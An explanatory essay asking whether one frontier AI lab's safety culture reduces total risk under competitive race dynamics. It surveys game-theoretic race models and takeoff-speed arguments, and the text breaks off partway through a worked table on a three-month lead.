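# Does one frontier AI lab's safety culture matter when competitors set the pace?

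## What is the argument that one lab's safety culture makes little difference?

A few companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Some of them, Anthropic most of all, claim that their own care in building AI makes the technology safer for everyone. Sceptics doubt that one careful company can change much. They argue that if it slows down, a competitor will train a similar model a few months later, and investors will move their money to that competitor in the meantime. Safety would then depend on constraints that bind every developer.

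Safety culture means the shared priorities and habits that determine how people in an organisation treat risk when they have no rule or instruction to follow. The term comes from the nuclear industry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear facilities to review documents and procedures. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing high-risk AI, lists some of what nuclear assessors look at: whether leaders are committed to safety, how staff report risks, how well staff understand those risks, and what share of resources goes to reducing them.

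NBC Los Angeles reported in *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model in April 2025 after some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt "off", and later wrote that this had been "the wrong call". A written policy can specify which test score blocks a release, but it can hardly specify how much weight a manager should give to a few experts who feel uneasy and cannot yet name the fault, so the company's habits settle that question. Another company with the same rulebook and test results might have held the model back for a week to find out what was bothering the testers.

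A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In December 2026 the leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four that International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* treats as contenders, and Meta competes with them. China has large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The group has no agreed boundary, but Anthropic has proposed a legal definition, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It covers any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that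 American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report published as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a motive to make the field look close, but 80,000 Hours' estimate for China, about six and a half months, falls within his range.

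### The argument, step by step

Two ideas carry most of the weight. Race dynamics are the pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals may arrive first. Replaceability is the claim that what one lab declines to do another will do, so that declining changes little. Put together, they give an argument of this shape:

1. Safety costs time or money.
2. Rivals gain from any delay.
3. Investors punish a lab that loses ground.
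4. Rivals supply whatever a cautious lab withholds.
5. Therefore the total risk from AI hardly depends on any one lab's safety culture.
6. Therefore only constraints that bind the whole industry help.

Many people state some of the six steps, but few state them all together. Lawfare quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI and wrote that even if one lab wants to develop AI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which "pushes all to speed up". Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a more general point on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes on careers and AI risk. He said that technology opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Dziuda, of the University of Chicago, drew a similar lesson from a mathematical model of the race. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race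 becomes", she told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Business Standard, reporting on the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, described a coordination problem: a slowdown may look rational if every major developer joins it, but a single company will struggle to sustain one while it believes a rival is still accelerating.

Steps 1 to 3 are reasons a lab will find it hard to stay cautious. Step 4 is the claim that caution would achieve little even if the lab managed it. A critic of Anthropic can accept either objection without the other, and evidence against one does not refute the other. For example, an investor who tolerates delays makes it easier for a lab to stay cautious, but a rival can still fill the gap.

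Step 1 needs Dafoe's qualification that much safety work also makes a product better. Customers do not want a model that deletes their files, so competition rewards this work. Competition puts pressure on labs to cut only the safety work that does nothing for performance. The argument is about that second kind of work, so a lab does not answer it by pointing to its reliable products.

The competitive pressure on a lab depends on its position in the race. Dafoe defines this pressure as dp/dx, the rate at which a developer's chance of winning (p) rises with the effort it puts into winning (x), with its rival's effort held fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs are level and one could raise its chance of finishing first from 50 to 60 per cent by moving a tenth of its staff from safety to capability work. It would have a strong incentive to do so. If the same lab had a two-year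 lead, the move might raise its chance only from 97 to 98 per cent, which would hardly justify the risk of an accident. By this definition, there is no competitive pressure on a lab so far behind that no effort would help it win, or on any lab if luck alone decides the winner.

Where the curve is steep, Dafoe expects some developers to drop out and the rest to put more into winning and less into everything else they value. This can happen even when an accident would hurt only the developer that caused it. He compares it to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, so bidders waste money competing even though each risks only its own. The effect gets much worse when outsiders bear part of the harm, as they would with a dangerous AI model. So on Dafoe's account the argument is strongest for labs that are level with each other, and by Amodei's figures the American labs nearly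 are.

Step 3, about investors, has some support from Anthropic itself. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, the company warned buyers that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, points out. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WPXI. That seems to count against the premise, but Tech Trenches also notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. At most, the episode shows that investors do not immediately punish every delay.

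Step 4 has drawn the most direct challenge. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs, now six or seven months behind, would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not closely follow American labs. Labs that rely on following the leader slow down when it does. But the estimate is for all American labs slowing together. If only one paused, its three or four American rivals might not need its help to keep going.

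### Three effects that the argument tends to merge

Suppose a lab trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, and delays its release for three months to build safeguards. The delay reduces the risk from the lab's own model, because criminals can't use it for those three months and it is harder to misuse afterwards. Rivals might respond by rushing out a competing model to win the waiting customers, or by copying the safeguards, or they might carry on as before. The delay's effect on total risk is the sum of its effects on the risk from every developer's models.

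People on both sides conflate these effects. Sceptics argue that a delay achieves nothing because a rival will release something similar, without asking how long the rival will take or how safe its model will be. Defenders assume that if one lab's models are safer, the world is too. Evidence that Anthropic tests its models more carefully than xAI would bear only on the first effect, not on whether xAI had changed anything in response.

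How much one lab's safety culture matters also depends on the kind of danger. One kind is an accident in which a lab loses control of its own system. Suppose that five labs each run an independent 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident of this kind in a given year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent. If one lab removes its own risk entirely and the others change nothing, the figure falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8 per cent. These inputs are again invented, but for any small risk, making one of five equally risky labs safe removes roughly a fifth of the danger. Sceptics may call that reduction small, but it is not negligible, and a rival does not cancel it simply by releasing a comparable model. The rival would have to run extra risks that it would otherwise have avoided.

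Step 5 is much easier to believe about misuse than about accidents, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. If four of five labs have good safeguards, the fifth may still serve that person nearly as well as five labs with weak safeguards would. A general claim that "total risk" does or does not depend on one lab's culture obscures this difference between misuse and accidents.

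### From "one lab changes little" to "only binding constraints help"

Even if step 5 is right, step 6 does not follow unless industry-wide constraints are achievable and would work. If governments will not impose them, or if developers can evade them, step 5 leads to the bleaker conclusion that no available option helps much.

Neither half of that premise is safe to assume. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is a serious attempt to show what such constraints could look like. It defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed what he thought was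 needed, and Anthropic could commit alone only to the first item, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. He wrote that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult without government support, and that the last item needs the cooperation of authoritarian states.

The word "only" in step 6 is also too strong. Somebody has to press for the constraints, and a lab may do so because of its culture. Two months after his first essay, Amodei published a sequel with an outline for legislation. International Business Times reports that critics described the labs' September understanding on slowing down as a cartel, and a company that writes the rules for its own industry deserves that suspicion. But if a lab's culture led it to lobby, and its lobbying helped produce a good law, that culture would have affected total risk through the constraints the sceptics recommend.

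### Two replies

Defenders of the single lab mostly give one of two answers. One is that norms spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top", which he describes as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". Other companies can adopt safety methods once a lab has published them. Good practices also attract good staff, which gives rivals who lose those staff a reason to match the practices. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided them, and those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This answer disputes step 5. If rivals copy a cautious lab as well as replacing it, the lab's influence is larger than its own share of the risk.

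The evidence here is the word of an interested party, who names neither the practices nor the companies that changed. He also concedes that the strategy works best for a lab that is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If the best practices are still badly inadequate, he argues, the improvement doesn't justify the race to superintelligence.

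The other answer is that culture shapes the decisions that rules leave to people inside a lab, such as whether to spend a day investigating an odd result or whether a junior engineer may stop a senior one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, calls culture a "permitting frame" because it gives a junior pilot legitimate grounds to overrule the captain when safety demands it. The paper also warns against treating culture as something a company can install like software, which should concern any lab that advertises its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a company's people actively look for hidden flaws before these cause an incident, not just whether a policy exists. A defender of safety culture can accept the first four steps of the argument and still give this answer, because it concerns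 accidents and oversights inside the lab, where a rival's model is no substitute for good judgement.

Statements by people who have left the labs partly support this reply and partly undermine it. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as the head of OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Lawfare). He plainly thought that culture mattered, but he was also reporting that it had given way. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, went further in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). If Coxon is right, the lab that both replies assume is cautious may not be cautious enough for the argument to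 matter.

The two camps also overlap somewhat. Dafoe, who gives the clearest account of competitive pressure, works on safety inside one of the competing labs. Amodei, the best-known believer in one lab's influence, wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Mowshowitz quotes that line with approval.

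## What do models of an AI race say one cautious developer can change?

Economists and AI researchers have modelled the AI race as a game in which each developer picks a speed or a level of safety, and its payoff depends on what the others pick. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. These models are useful because one lab's caution achieves nothing in some of them and a good deal in others, and readers can see which assumption makes the difference. They can't predict what OpenAI or Google will do next year.

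### Two teams and the gap between them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the resulting disaster ruins everyone.

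A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. The leader plans to run at safety level s. If the runner-up lets this happen, it can expect (1 − e)s. Its alternative is to undercut. To win, it has to make up the gap by reducing its own safety to just below s − D, and its payoff is then about s − D, because that is now the chance that its own AI works. Undercutting pays when

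s − D > (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > D/e.

At any safety level above D/e, the runner-up cuts its safety to take the lead, and the leader cuts its own to regain it. They keep cutting until they reach D/e, where the extra danger from a further cut would cancel what the runner-up would gain by winning. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the winner's safety is the smaller of 1 and D/e.

With a gap (D) of 0.1 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The runner-up gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by letting the leader win and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by undercutting, so it gains nothing by undercutting. Either doubling the gap to 0.2 or halving enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.4. The race is completely safe only when the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

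A gap of 0.1 is the advantage a team would gain by giving up a tenth of the maximum precautions. Nobody has worked out how many months of real lead that would be.

### Whose enmity matters

Safety culture could enter this model through enmity, e. A team that cares more about AI going well than about who builds it has a low e. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmities only in a footnote, as a possible refinement, so what follows extends their model and is not one of their results.

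Let the leader's enmity be e₁ and the runner-up's e₂. The runner-up now compares s − D with (1 − e₂)s, so the limit on the winner's safety is D/e₂, which doesn't depend on e₁. The leader's enmity would matter only if a low e₁ made the leader prefer to lose, which it never does. When the leader runs at D/e₂, the runner-up is just behind it at D/e₂ − D. Letting the runner-up win would give the leader (1 − e₁)(D/e₂ − D), which is less than the D/e₂ it gets by winning, even when e₁ is zero.

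With D = 0.1 again, a generous leader (e₁ = 0.1) and a hostile runner-up (e₂ = 0.5), safety is 0.2, the same as when both were hostile. If the leader is hostile and the runner-up is generous, the limit becomes 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is full safety. In this model, a leading lab therefore changes nothing by saying it would be happy for a careful rival to win, unless the rival feels the same way about the leader.

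The leader can try to reduce its rival's enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give away part of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad compared with winning, so enmity falls. Suppose firms pledge half the winnings, and a firm counts money that goes to charity as only 0.2 worse than money of its own. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.28, and safety at D = 0.1 rises from 0.2 to 0.36. In the paper's design, the pledge takes effect only after all competitors have signed. If only the leader made it, with the same payoffs, the runner-up's enmity would be 0.35 and safety would be about 0.29. That gain is smaller, but the leader can get it without anyone's agreement if the runner-up believes the promise.

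### A leader that refuses to cut

Culture could also show itself as stubbornness. Suppose the leader holds to a fixed level of safety however hard the race becomes. This too goes beyond the paper, but it needs only the same payoffs. The outcomes for D = 0.1 and e = 0.5 are:

| What the leader does | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to the race, down to 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
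| Holds at 0.25, and the rival knows it | Runner-up | 0.15 | 85% |
| Holds at 0.6, and the rival knows it | Runner-up | 0.5 | 50% |
| Holds at 1, and the rival knows it | Runner-up | 0.9 | 10% |
| Holds at 0.6, but the rival expects 0.2 | Runner-up | 0.1 | 90% |

A leader that refuses to lower its safety level loses every time, but its caution can still make disaster much less likely. The runner-up can win by being only slightly less careful than the leader, so if it knows the leader is very careful, it can be fairly careful itself. A small amount of extra caution by the leader makes disaster more likely, because the winner is then a slightly less careful team with little room to add caution of its own. With these numbers, the leader's extra caution reduces the risk only if its safety level is above 0.3.

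The last row is the most awkward for a secretive lab with a good safety culture. If its rival doesn't know the lab is being cautious, the rival keeps cutting corners as if the race were as fierce as before, and wins at the lower level of safety it had already chosen.

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would prefer to keep its safety level at 1. Losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.9 is worth 0.45 to it, while winning the ordinary race is worth 0.2. But it can't hold to that level without some way to commit itself. Once the runner-up had settled at 0.9, the leader could cut its own precautions slightly and win almost safely. The runner-up would expect this, and both would start cutting precautions again.

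A cautious runner-up can let the leader be more cautious too. If the runner-up will not go below a safety level of 0.6 and the leader knows it, the leader can win at 0.7.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. The developer with the better score always wins, and a runner-up knows exactly how much safety it has to give up. A real runner-up that isn't sure how far behind it is might cut much more safety than it needs to.

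### Information and the number of teams

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows every team's. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.4, their formulas give a 60 per cent chance of disaster when nobody knows any capability, 82 per cent when teams know only their own, and 73 per cent when all capabilities are public. Which of the last two cases is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.

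Adding teams also usually raises the chance of disaster. Going from two teams to five raises the 60 per cent figure to 84 per cent, and the 73 per cent figure to 87 per cent. But adding teams lowers the chance when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. If capabilities run up to 5 instead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

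The finding on information is compatible with the last row of the table above, where a rival's ignorance did the damage, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind pushes a team to move faster, but a team can slow down if it learns that the rival has bound itself to limits.

### Commitments that move rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Spending on safety lowers the risk of what the researchers call doom but delays arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more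 cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

This happens because a firm's best speed depends on how fast the others are going. When one firm slows down, the others need less speed to keep the same chance of winning, so they can move money into safety. The result would reverse if their best response to a slower rival were to speed up and take the lead. The authors claim only that commitment devices help "in some environments".

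The commitment also has to be convincing. A chief executive's statement that safety comes first is easy to make and to abandon, so it gives a rival no reason to slow down. Culture might serve as a commitment if outsiders could see that the lab's engineers would refuse to rush, because managers would find such habits hard to overturn. But competitors would also find those habits hard to observe, and by the calculation above, caution that a rival cannot see may be worse than none.

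In the same model, however, when there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. A firm that dropped out would still suffer the catastrophe if another firm caused it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an extreme version of this reasoning. In its model, the shared risk of catastrophe cancels out of each side's choice between moving first and moving second. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, catastrophe is worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever wins. The expected values of winning and losing are then 7 and 1.4. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, they fall to 4 and 0.8, but winning is still worth five times as much as losing, so fear of catastrophe gives neither side a reason to hold back. This result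 assumes that the danger is the same whoever wins, which a lab with a strong safety culture denies. In Armstrong's model, the winner's own precautions determine the danger, so it no longer cancels out.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It disputes the view, held by people who favour racing, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If racing does have this effect, a developer can't treat its rival's speed as fixed when it chooses its own.

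### When two profit-seeking firms keep to a safe pace

In all the models described so far, developers choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Each picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks them at the smaller rate β.

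Whether the firms race or keep to the safe pace depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs. The first is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow down from full speed to g. This is (1 − g)(α − β), because each firm makes less progress but also loses less to its rival's progress. The second is the profit growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone, which is (1 − g)α, because its rival stays at full speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

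- When the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms never settle at a safe pace.
- Between the cutoffs there are two equilibria. If each expects the other to race, both race, and if each expects the other to hold to the safe pace, both hold.
- Above the upper cutoff, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

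The middle region matters most to the argument about a single lab. In an example with the danger at 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its current profits. If the leader slows down and its rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.340. If the rival races only until it catches up and then keeps to the safe pace too, the leader gets about 0.370. So a lone slowdown lowers the leader's value by about 1.5 per cent, while a slowdown that the rival eventually joins raises it by about 7 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that the leader rejects the slowdown when it expects the rival to keep racing. But the loss is small enough that a leader with a modest preference for safety, or a modest hope that its rival will follow, might well slow down anyway.

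Cooperation also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium with pacing, the leader waits while the firm behind races, and both keep to the safe pace only once that firm has caught up. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it never stops.

Hidden capabilities make this harder. Suppose a rival sees a firm's model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains an extra lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. In the middle region, firms pace honestly because a rival that catches them racing will race too, but this deters them less if the rival responds late. With a constant danger of 0.9 in the paper's formula, the firms level at the start and the other numbers as before, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows indefinitely. Honest pacing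 is worth 0.40, so cheating becomes the better choice once the lag is long enough.

The paper's practical lesson is that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator placed inside the company. Such a commitment resembles the one step on Amodei's September list that Anthropic could take alone. But one firm's openness would only reassure its rival. It would not stop that rival from cheating in secret.

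Two assumptions limit what we can learn about culture from the model. The safety threshold rises at its own pace whatever the firms do, so being unusually good at safety research makes no difference. The firms also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm to society as well. A leader whose culture made it weigh that harm would act as if the danger were higher, and might slow down first in cases where a pure profit-seeker would not. But if its rival kept racing, slowing down would keep things safe only until the rival caught up.

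### Splitting the incentive to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the pressure comes from each source. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research during a period when AI does more and more of that research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them own. An extra month of delay is worth accepting only if it removes enough danger, a requirement Gan calls the hurdle.

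An industry acting as one would accept each month of delay if it cut the danger by at least 0.25 per cent, a threshold that reflects only impatience. For a lab in a race, the threshold is 8.3 per cent. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 points from the contest for commercial leadership. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. That guarantees the contest a large share, so the figures do not prove that attitudes to risk hardly matter beside rivalry. The shares also depend on the order of the calculation. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 per cent if the labs' neglect of the other two-thirds of the danger is removed first.

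That second calculation gives a rough idea of what safety culture could do if every lab had it. If each lab took into account all the danger its own research adds, but still competed as hard as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement from an AI Futures Project scenario, not an estimate, so the direction of the change deserves more trust than its size.

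When a single lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. The chance of winning that it gives up passes to them, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But with three labs, each rival's odds of winning also move from one in three towards even, where a head start matters most, and this gives them a reason to speed up. For a small act of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps without it, where N is the number of labs. For three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the value in the main example, so rivals there don't respond at all. For five labs it is 15. A larger act of restraint does make the rivals in the example slow down, though only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

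A lab might instead lower the danger for everyone by making safety research more productive. In Gan's model, a 25 per cent increase in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if no lab changed its speed. The labs respond by racing faster, but the chance still falls to 66 per cent, so most of the benefit remains.

A safety-minded founder should worry that adding labs raises the risk in this model, from 53 per cent with two racing labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. A careful company that enters the race adds a competitor, so it has to do enough good in other ways to offset that harm. These calculations treat all labs as alike, so they overstate the harm from an entrant that is more careful than the rest.

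### Imitation, and an experiment with people

The Anh Han and co-authors have modelled a cruder choice, SAFE or UNSAFE, in a population of firms that copy whoever earns more. An unsafe firm saves the cost of precautions and moves faster, at some risk of disaster. *Both eyes open* (2023), which extends the model to include regulators, describes a "dilemma zone", a range of risks and speeds in which society would prefer firms to be safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Other firms in this zone don't copy a cautious firm, because unsafe firms earn more. The model leaves out copying for other reasons, such as to keep staff or avoid embarrassment.

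In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put a similar choice to people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. Players who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

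The higher maximums sharply reduced the expected payoff from recklessness. Two players who always chose Unsafe would tie, and at the 90 per cent maximum each could expect about 7 units, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. People in that group still played Unsafe often.

The results did not support either of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference, and participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

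The strongest pattern was reciprocity. In a level race, players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect of being ahead or behind was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a fifth in another (p = 0.113), which is too weak to rule out chance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results are not strong enough to show that falling behind drives unsafe development.

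The reciprocity is moderately good news for a cautious developer, because people were more likely to play Safe when their rival had just done so. But the researchers warn that these associations don't prove one move caused the next. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the danger in the formal models falls on everybody. And in a field of four or five companies, each has several rivals to react to, any of which may be playing Unsafe.

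### Which assumptions decide the answer

The table sorts the assumptions by what they do to one developer's caution. "Extended" marks results that go beyond the original paper.

| Assumption | Effect of one developer's caution | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of disaster is the same whoever wins | Useless | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* |
| The leader has low enmity but cannot bind itself | Useless, since the limit depends on the runner-up's enmity | Armstrong and colleagues, extended |
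| The danger is low compared with the profit growth from racing | Useless, since both firms race | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Firms copy whoever earns most, and unsafe firms earn more | Useless as an example to others | *Both eyes open* |
| The runner-up has low enmity, or is known to refuse deep cuts in safety | Helpful | Armstrong and colleagues, extended |
| The leader commits to much more safety than the race allows, and the rival believes it | Helpful, though the leader loses | Armstrong and colleagues, extended |
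| Rivals believe a commitment and need less speed as a result | Helpful | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| The rival will keep to the safe pace once level, and each soon sees the other's progress | Helpful | Fudenberg and Koh |
| The prize is very large compared with what a lab keeps without it | Helpful, since rivals slow down too | Gan |
| The prize is smaller, or there are many labs | Weakened, since rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up | Gan |
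| The leader's extra caution is slight, or the rival does not know of it | Harmful | Armstrong and colleagues, extended |
| The cautious developer is an additional competitor, otherwise like the rest | Harmful in most cases | Armstrong and colleagues; Gan |

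## How large a lead, and how fast a takeoff, would make one lab's culture decisive?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be fully careful only if its advantage is at least as large as its rival's enmity, but nobody has converted that advantage into months. The value of a month's lead depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI capability rises once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. If the rise takes ten years, a lab three months ahead has rivals with nearly the same capability at every stage, and governments have time to see what goes wrong and respond. If it takes six weeks, the same lab could go from roughly today's systems to ones far beyond human ability before its nearest rival's takeoff had begun. Outsiders would have no time to intervene, so the outcome would depend on how that lab's staff behaved.

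### Can one lab pull out of reach?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that one project's lead in AI could be decisive. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. In his account, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does its own research, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress can accelerate. Bostrom argued that if takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, two independent projects would almost never go through it at the same time, and even a small lead would be enough. If it lasted decades, he expected many projects to go through it together. He thought either outcome was possible if it lasted months or years.

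Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a smoother path in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it and put it to use. The leader's next breakthrough would then be a modest step beyond tools its competitors already had. He called takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be far faster than any growth in history. Smooth growth could still give one lab a decisive lead, because if progress is fast enough, a lab three months behind will have much less capable AI.

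Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have studied a narrower mechanism, in which AI improves its own algorithms without new chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that each round of improvement would come sooner than the last if doubling research effort more than doubled the quality of the software, and that progress would slow if it less than doubled it. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. The usual objection is that researchers need computing power for their experiments, so a million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of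 their time waiting.

Others expect a much more abrupt takeoff. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who says that human friction used to leave time between models for people to test and adapt. Once AI runs the whole research process, Hammond expects leaps that used to take three to six months to happen at least every 24 hours. At that rate, a rival seven weeks behind would be 49 leaps behind. Hammond bases this forecast on extending trends, but a trend in model releases is weak evidence about a process that nobody has yet run.

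In a slower example from the AI Futures Project, which is not a forecast, a lab going at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. A lab with a three-month lead would be alone in that dangerous stretch for three months, and at least one rival would be in it too for the other fifteen. A lab goes through all of takeoff alone only if its lead is longer than takeoff. Otherwise, the culture of the labs close behind matters as well as the leader's.

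### A three-month lead, worked through

Suppose a lab with a three-month lead reaches the point where AI makes its research five times as fast. Its rival continues at the old pace, reaches the same point three months later, and then speeds up just as much. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace.

| Months since the leader crossed | Leader's position | Rival's position | Gap |
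|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

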